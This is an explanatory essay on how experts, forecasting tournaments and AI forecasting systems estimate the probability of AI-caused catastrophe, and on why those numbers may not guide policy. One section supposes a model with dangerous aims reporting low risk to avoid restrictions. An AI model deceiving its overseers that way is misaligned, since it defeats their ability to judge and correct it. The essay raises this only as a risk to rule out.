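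The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI under different rates of AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The experts also attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

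A single forecaster who gave slow progress a 75% chance and rapid progress a 25% chance would arrive at the panel's overall figure of 2% by 2050. But medians from many people may not combine this way, and progress could also fall between slow and rapid.

LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally misstated the average expert's forecast as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute had asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress, which leaves about half for the middle scenario.

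A share of votes is different from a probability. One panellist might be certain that the votes would split this way, and therefore that the middle scenario would win. Another might expect everyone to agree in 2030, without knowing on which scenario, and give the same three numbers as probabilities. The answers don't show which a panellist meant. Rapid progress could also win every vote without everything in its description having happened, because it only has to be the closest of the three.

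Readers pointed out the mistake, and in November 2025 the institute reworded the report to describe the 23% as an expected share of panellists. The numbers stayed the same, but they no longer supported the report's most quotable claim.

### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

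For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as a global collapse of democracy. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a trial because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

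The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
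| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems with unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5%. The team kept its description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few company guidelines. The difference between the columns is therefore a poor guide to what any particular policy would achieve.

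The percentages can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe. For 18 catastrophes with a 10% chance each, that chance would be 10% if they always happened together and 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall probability, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong in either of the top two rows.

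The experts agreed on some matters, for instance that the public is highly exposed to AI risks and that developers and governments have most of the responsibility for reducing them. They disagreed about catastrophe, and their sharpest disagreements about severity were over how much probability to give the worst level. Although people often associate Delphi studies with consensus, the team reported means without testing for it. The 21.5% has a confidence interval of about 17% to 26%, but this describes the uncertainty in the average, and individual answers varied much more widely.

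The news coverage left out part of the threshold for a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI acquires the ability to make dangerous weapons or does harm on a scale that "could kill millions". A statement from the University of Queensland (2026) gave the full threshold, under which a catastrophe could consist entirely of financial losses.

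### Why the two panels seem to disagree

The Delphi panel gave one type of AI risk a more than 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts gave all AI risks combined at most a 1% chance of doing so by the same year, even with rapid progress.

| | Delphi study | LEAP's catastrophe question |
|---|---|---|
| Harm required | 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years |
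| Period | To September 2030 | To 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| People asked | Specialists in AI risk | Computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy experts |
| Form of the answer | 100 points divided among five levels, for each of 24 risks | One probability for AI as a whole |
| Figure reported | Mean | Median |

Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in thresholds. To meet LEAP's, an event must cause about 800 times as many deaths, and financial losses don't count. The same experts on the panel gave a 62% probability to the smaller event by 2050 and only 2% to the global catastrophe, which shows how much the threshold can matter.

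Matching the time periods, by contrast, widens the gap, because the Delphi experts estimated harm over only five years and their figures should therefore be lower than LEAP's figures for 2050. LEAP's smaller event allows a fairer comparison, since it has the same financial threshold as the Delphi study and a far lower death toll. Taking a quarter of 62% puts the LEAP experts' estimate of such an event by 2031 at roughly 16%. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but the LEAP figure should be higher than the Delphi figure, since any single AI-driven event that met the Delphi threshold for deaths or losses would also count here. It is lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone, so some disagreement remains after allowing for both threshold and period.

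The sample may explain part of the remaining difference. The Delphi experts work on AI risk, and each rated the risks closest to their own work, which may especially worry them. LEAP's experts come from a broader range of jobs, but in its first three waves, economists, computer scientists, and people from industry and policy gave broadly similar forecasts of AI progress. Any effect of the sample is therefore more likely to come from who volunteers for a study of AI risk than from their professions.

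The form of the question probably matters at least as much. Delphi experts could count losses that build up over five years or a slow decline of democracy, neither of which is an "event". In the business-as-usual scenario, they also had to assume no new safeguards, while LEAP's forecasters could expect governments to respond. The Delphi experts had to divide their points among five boxes, and Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people who spread probability over a list of categories lean towards equal shares, which would be 20% for each box. Six risks received less than 10% for the worst level, so the experts did not simply split their points evenly, but even a slight pull towards 20% would greatly inflate a probability that should be 1%.

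Finally, a mean gives extra weight to the most worried experts. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the mean was nearly twice the median. If the Delphi answers were similarly skewed, the 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 12%, which is below LEAP's 16%. The two panels may disagree much less than their headline figures suggest. The best way to find out would be to ask both groups both questions and combine the answers in the same way.

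### Who answers, and what they know

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. About 760 respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. They make up about half of those analysed and roughly 4% of the people invited. The share among all AI researchers could be different, because the 90% who did not respond might have answered differently.

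AI Impacts makes a good case that worried researchers have not distorted its survey results much. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, since they are unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about the subject.

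Other differences between respondents and non-respondents are harder to rule out. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia also responded less often, but were more worried about extinction. Neither difference seems likely to change the overall result much. Staff at the leading AI companies may be a larger gap, since they now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. LEAP recruits some of them directly, but only 20 of the 339 experts in its early waves worked at five of the leading companies.

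The Delphi study is more open to self-selection. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email or through other participants, and 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel, about 40%, came through a public form or professional networks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions professors, policymakers, risk managers from banks and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. All panelists needed relevant experience or publications, but people who choose a career in AI risk and then volunteer for a study of it probably take the danger more seriously than most. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, two members worked for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study, but two people are too few to have had much effect on most of the averages.

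Even a representative sample of AI experts might forecast badly. A researcher who can train a language model doesn't necessarily know how a power grid fails, how criminals choose their victims or how quickly a parliament can pass a law, and the death toll from AI depends on all of these. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. They chose specialists because a generalist would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to trust the panel's ranking of the risks more than its percentages.

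The ranking also depends on what experts are asked. When the team asked all its experts which three risks concerned them most, excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24, but it ranked twentieth by estimated severity. One possible reason is that the question about concerns let every expert choose from all the risks, including those outside their own field.

Experts have made large errors even about AI itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This does not show that the experts also underestimated the risk, because someone can underestimate how soon new capabilities will arrive and still overestimate the chance that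 they lead to disaster. In an earlier tournament, domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, and it will be decades before it is clear which group was right.

Grace gives two reasons for running the surveys anyway. Thousands of answers have disproved the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, however unreliable each number may be. Officials deciding whether to regulate AI also rely on guesses about the future, usually without stating them. Both are good reasons to ask researchers what they think, but neither helps determine whether 10% is a better estimate of the danger than 2%.

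## Forecasting tournaments and AI forecasters

Forecasting tournaments, unlike opinion surveys, track how accurate each participant has been. Organisers ask many questions whose answers will become known, score every forecast, and give more weight to people who score well. This could help decide between a 2% and a 10% risk, if skill on the scored questions carries over to catastrophes that may be decades away. AI systems now enter tournaments too, and since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has published AI estimates of catastrophic risk alongside those of its human panel.

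### How a tournament works

Organisers first turn a general concern into a question specific enough for an outsider to settle. "Will AI get good at maths?" is too vague, so they might instead ask "Will an AI system win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2030?" They still have to say who marks the answers and whether the system may use the internet. They also set a closing date, name the source that will settle the question, and choose a scoring rule such as the Brier score.

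Forecasters can change their answers as news arrives, and organisers usually average the score over every day the question was open, so people who notice important news early get better (lower) scores. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event then happens. A forecaster who says 30% for 60 days and 80% for the other 40 scores 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.31. Moving to 80% after only 20 days would have lowered the score to 0.13.

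Many tournaments put forecasters in teams, where they share research and criticise one another's reasoning. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells forecasts by teams of superforecasters, but the trials come from earlier academic research.

Organisers then combine the forecasts. If one person says 10% and another says 40%, a plain average is 25%. If the first has a much better record and gets three times the weight, the result is 17.5%. Some organisers also push the combined forecast away from 50%, to account for forecasters having different evidence. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that would justify 70% by itself. Together, the three pieces justify odds of (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, which is a probability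 of 93%. But if all three relied on the same newspaper article, the combined forecast should stay at 70%.

Philip Tetlock's research made these methods popular. For *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts from 284 specialists, who did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. From 2011 to 2015 he helped run the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament organised by a US intelligence research agency. The project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams. Most stayed near the top the following year, which luck alone would not explain. Most of the questions they forecast closed within about a year.

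### Scoring a forecast before anyone knows the outcome

Tournament organisers can't wait until 2100 to reward forecasters for accurate long-range predictions. In 2021 Ezra Karger and three co-authors proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group will say. The organisers form two groups that can't communicate, and score each person in one group against the median forecast of the other.

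Suppose a forecaster reports r and the other group's median will be M, which the forecaster expects to be μ on average. With a squared penalty, the score to expect is

(r − μ)² + the variance of M,

and this is smallest when r equals μ. The forecaster should therefore report the best available guess of the other group's answer. If the other group is competent and is also trying to find the truth, the best guess of its answer is usually the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth.

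*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that randomly assigned people to ordinary scoring, reciprocal scoring or no scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced much more accurate forecasts than no scoring and slightly less accurate ones than ordinary scoring, though the latter difference could have been due to chance. People spent as much time and consulted as many sources under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring. However, the experiment more closely resembled a related method that uses a trusted estimate in place of the truth, so it is weaker evidence about cases where two groups can be scored only against each other. A second study showed that reciprocal scoring is practical for a question with no observable answer, but could not show that it is accurate.

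The method fails when both groups make the same mistake. Each group's forecast is the truth plus a shared error s plus an error of its own, a or b. The difference between them is

(truth + s + a) − (truth + s + b) = a − b,

so the shared error has no effect on the score. If the true risk is 5% but everyone has learned from the same optimistic sources, one group might say 0.9% and the other 1.1%. Both would score almost perfectly.

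Reciprocal scoring can also discourage a forecaster from correcting an error that others share. Someone who has a good private reason to believe the probability is 5%, but expects the other group to say 1%, will get the best score by reporting 1%. Recruiting the two groups from different professions makes a shared error less likely, but forecasters may then have to predict an answer they think is wrong, in which case they no longer report what they believe.

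### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply these methods to existential risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages:

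1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts did the same with other experts.
3. The organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together.
4. Each team read another team's forecasts and arguments, and its members made their final revisions.

Participants could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes accuracy prizes for questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. For later dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, asking participants for their own beliefs and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Participants therefore did not have to hide unusual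 beliefs to get a better score, but they also had no financial reason to think hard about their own answers for 2100.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.38%. Dividing each group's medians gives a rough estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about one in four for the experts and one in five for the superforecasters. This suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe and had similar views about how often a catastrophe would kill everyone.

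Months of debate hardly reduced the disagreement, even though both groups had plenty of time and prizes for persuading people. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one side initially put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%, and they too remained far apart.

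### What the first scores showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, with a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

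Both groups also underestimated AI progress. They had forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
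|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One cause, unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, probably explains much of all four surprises. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts over the superforecasters on AI progress by a factor of between two and four. If the four were independent, multiplying the probabilities would show that the experts had given the combined result about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters had.

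The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The two groups were equally accurate overall but not on every subject, so an official who only cares about AI should look at the AI questions separately.

Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even this median did no better than extending the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat predicting no change.

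The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy therefore did not show whose long-range risk estimates to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. This isn't very surprising, since a person who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% can agree about the price of hydrogen in 2024.

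The AI questions are more relevant, because faster progress is probably more dangerous. In the institute's expert panel, LEAP, the median forecast of catastrophe was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. If the same ratio applied to extinction, a superforecaster who had expected slow progress and now expected rapid progress would raise their forecast from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%. The rest of the gap may depend on whether people can keep very capable AI under control, and none of the 38 resolved questions tests that.

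More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will provide more evidence about who understood the speed of AI progress, but still little about what happens afterwards.

### How an AI forecaster answers a question

A tournament needs months of work from people who are hard to recruit. AI forecasters, which are language models with added tools for research and estimation, can answer in minutes and repeat the work every week. The top-ranked system on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark comes from a company called Cassi AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the institute describes how it works:

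1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves current information and removes what is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models make forecasts and explain them.
4. Another model analyses the reasoning and gives the final probability.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a trial of a similar system from the company FutureSearch. The question was whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system started several subordinate agents, read about the relevant technology and after five minutes gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A competing system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5% to 10%.

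The three agree well, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right. FutureSearch's system reached its low figure by listing obstacles that would all have to be overcome, including the biology of about 200 viruses, the cost of air-cleaning equipment and people's reluctance to use a nasal spray every day. Critics of long chains in AI risk models would say that such a list can make an event look less likely than it is.

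Developers often adjust an AI forecaster's final probabilities. One method, Platt scaling, uses past results to learn how much more or less extreme to make the forecasts. A simple version raises the odds to a power. With an illustrative power of 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved AI forecasters' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. It also reports that 38% of the winning entries in one tournament set upper and lower limits on their forecasts to avoid errors that would badly hurt their scores.

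These adjustments could badly distort a forecast of catastrophe. The same power of 1.5 would reduce a forecast of 0.47% to about 0.03%, although it would make little difference to one near 50%. A lower limit of 1% would more than double the 0.47%. Developers tune both adjustments on ordinary questions, where forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score almost the same, so they would hardly notice the distortion.

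Developers like to test their systems on questions that have already resolved, because they get results immediately. But a model may have learned the answer in training, or a web search may return an article from after the event. Telling the model to ignore the answer doesn't solve this. The Metaculus synthesis cites an experiment in which models told to pretend they did not know the outcome had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that had no information about it. Metaculus therefore distrusts several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters and prefers tests on future events.

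### The claim of parity

ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, avoids this problem by using unresolved questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often require judgement about unusual events.

In October 2025 superforecasters were still more accurate than large language models. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample (lower is better). By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute no longer found a statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the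 superforecasters' median on market questions.

A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters differ in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 41% of the time. This result does not prove that they are equally accurate, because small samples can produce high p-values even when a real difference exists. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15, so the evidence of a difference was stronger for them but still inconclusive.

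Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters answered in July 2024 and never competed directly with the AI systems of 2026. The institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between questions asked two years apart, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and had little opportunity to update their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are important parts of their method. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that developers can submit many AI entries, which gives them more chances of a good result. The company has a commercial interest here, but these are fair criticisms of the comparison. The institute plans to bring in superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

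ForecastBench results are also harder to interpret because the benchmark usually gives forecasters the current market price. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined how much forecasters added to the price, and published the code. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did slightly better, but with so many entries, about two could look this good by luck. Dominus still takes both results seriously because other people had singled out those two entries before the analysis.

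Plain language models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench tests some models with and without it, using an index on which higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50. Typical scores were 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters also had the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations, so it did not give the AI systems an unfair advantage over them. But human extinction has no good market price, because nobody could collect the winnings. An AI system forecasting AI catastrophe must either do without the information that helps it most on ForecastBench or use published expert estimates instead.

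Metaculus has compared AI systems with its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, on the same questions at the same time. The Pros won all four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, although one margin was small enough to be due to chance. In May 2026 they were still about 16 points ahead of the best plain models, which were gaining about 0.9 points a month. Astral Codex Ten estimated that research tools had reduced the gap to about 5 points, or roughly six months of progress, by July. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third.

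The best AI systems are therefore probably close to the best individual forecasters on events within the next few months, and possibly a little behind teams of them, but they may not improve much further. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already near the limit that chance imposes. If they are right, AI forecasters will be cheaper and faster than superforecasters but not much more accurate.

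### AI forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO) on 11 September 2026. AIRO selects the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems, and takes at most one model from each product family. The first four were Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5.1. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The process runs every week.

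The launch forecasts date from 10 September. For each question, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median of the four models' answers:

| Deadline | Global catastrophe caused by AI | Global catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Dividing the increases by the time between deadlines gives a rough annual risk. For AI, it rises from 0.01% in the first year to about 0.14% a year through 2030 and 0.28% a year between 2031 and 2050, then falls to about 0.13%. Taken together, the models imply that the most dangerous period is the 2030s and 2040s.

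For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest estimate, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The median was 6%, which is the average of the middle two estimates, so neither of those can be below 4.5%. Opus 5's estimate was therefore well below the other three, which were fairly close together. The mean was 5.25%.

The models' 6% estimate is three times the 2% that LEAP's experts gave for 2050. AI accounts for about 70% of total catastrophic risk by 2050 in the models' forecasts and about half in the experts'. The models had access to three more months of news and may have applied the definition differently. Their estimates may also be wrong. The parity result offers only limited support for them, because it comes from questions that resolve quickly and because Cassi's system, which did best, is not one of the four models.

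Astral Codex Ten shows how hard it is to know when to trust AI forecasters. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The blog's author supports such a treaty and admitted that he rejected the answers as soon as they challenged his views. But he also reasonably argued that forecasters have proved themselves on elections and wars in the next year, while there is much less evidence about their skill on strange events many years away.

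### Checking conditional forecasts

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. In September the models' median forecast for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which gave a one-in-four chance of a higher score. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

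Testing an AI forecaster takes longer on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, because organisers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. If each of a hundred conditions has a 10% chance, about ninety forecasts will never receive a score. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't establish skill on conditional ones, since a forecaster can know how likely two events are without knowing how one affects the other.

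Researchers can find some errors without waiting, by checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses rules such as

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C).

Suppose a model gives 50%, 40% and 50% for the three terms on the left. The chance of all three events should then be 10%. If the model's direct estimate of that chance is 15%, at least one of its four estimates is wrong. This check works as well for events in 2100 as for events next week. But a consistent model could still overestimate or underestimate every risk.

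AIRO's conditional forecasts should pass a similar test. If a model assigns equal probability to scores above and below its median, its overall risk forecast must be the average of its forecasts for the two cases. With an overall forecast of 0.47%, a forecast of 0.6% in the high case would require 0.34% in the low case.

Even a consistent conditional forecast doesn't show what causes the risk. High scores in March 2027 could raise the forecast because that month's models are dangerous, or because high scores suggest years of fast progress. Only the first would give a regulator reason to think that restricting those models would help. Astral Codex Ten points out that people can ask an AI forecaster directly about the effect of an action, whereas a market can only pay out on what happens. This is useful, but the forecaster's answer is even harder to score, because nobody sees what would have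 happened without the action.

### When models share their errors

Combining forecasts helps because people's mistakes partly cancel out. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that this depends on how independent their errors are, and that a crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen professional is often modest. If n forecasters have errors of equal size (variance σ²) and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average error is

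σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.2, averaging four forecasts reduces the error variance by 60%. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging four reduces it by only 15%, and adding more forecasters can never reduce it by more than 20%.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are likely to be correlated. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, which limits the value of adding more of them to a group. The best groups combined models that were accurate but made different mistakes. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

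AIRO selects models for their general capability and does not aim for this kind of diversity. Its rule allows only one model from each product family, but two of the four launch models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Choosing a slightly weaker model from a third company might make the median more accurate. The institute could test this on ForecastBench, although the results would cover only short-range questions.

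Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that language models give similar answers about AI risk. He asked 241 models without web access the AI Impacts survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

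This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and others may have relied on them without mentioning it. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, modified by their developers' training. If so, the 241 models' answers are closer to repeats of one estimate than to independent expert opinions. Reciprocal scoring would make the problem worse, since each model could get a high score by predicting that the others would say about 10%.

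The models Kauk asked also gave somewhat different answers when he repeated the question. Only about half of the variation in single answers came from consistent differences between models and settings, and the rest came from differences between runs. Averaging five runs made the answers much more reliable. Anyone who sees a small weekly change in an automated risk forecast should therefore check whether it is larger than the change from asking the same question twice.

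### AI systems as judges of their own danger

Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Capable models might assess the danger more accurately, perhaps because they have some information about their own abilities. Other studies have found that language models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly and can describe habits they acquired in training. But expensive models may also have been trained on more text about AI risk, or their developers may have trained them to treat it as more serious. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which is weak evidence that estimates do not rise with capability.

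A company could train a model to sound reassuring about its products, or to sound worried because its leaders are. It could also influence the answers unintentionally, since training a model to be modest or to defer to experts may change its answers about extinction. When Opus 5 gives 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gives 7.5%, the difference could come from better reasoning in one model or from their developers' preferences.

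A model that had acquired dangerous aims would also have a reason to report a low risk to avoid restrictions, so its forecast would be most misleading when the danger was greatest. Nothing in the AIRO or Kauk results suggests that this has happened. In 88% of the answers to Kauk's question, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a disaster, which would be odd if they were trying to hide that danger. But people have to rule out deception by other means before they can treat a model's forecast as evidence of safety, because a good score on questions about elections doesn't rule it out.

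Kauk suggests training models without any published estimates of AI risk and then asking them the question, which would at least separate judgement from repetition. If they still answered about 10%, copying published figures could not be the whole explanation. If their answers ranged from almost zero to 70%, as the researchers' answers do, current models' agreement would probably come from what they have read.

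## Whether these probabilities can guide policy

A government looking for a probability of AI catastrophe can choose between 2% from an expert panel, 6% from four AI systems and, for a somewhat different outcome, 10% from a survey of researchers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that it should not base policy on any of them. They first published this argument in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and republished it in autumn 2026 because p(doom) was attracting more political attention than ever. They object to governments acting on estimates of existential risk from AI, but in the new preface they say that quantitative forecasts are generally a good thing and that Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

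### Three ways to defend a number

A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. A different choice of similar drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The choice of comparison cases matters more for political events. Philip Tetlock has noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The cases people have used for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, help little in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

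A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help researchers calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives the example of physicists who worried in 1942 that an atomic explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the energy would escape faster than the reaction could release it. Nobody has equations like these for the behaviour of companies, governments and AI systems. Carlsmith's chain of premises is structured like a theory, but each number in it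 is a judgement.

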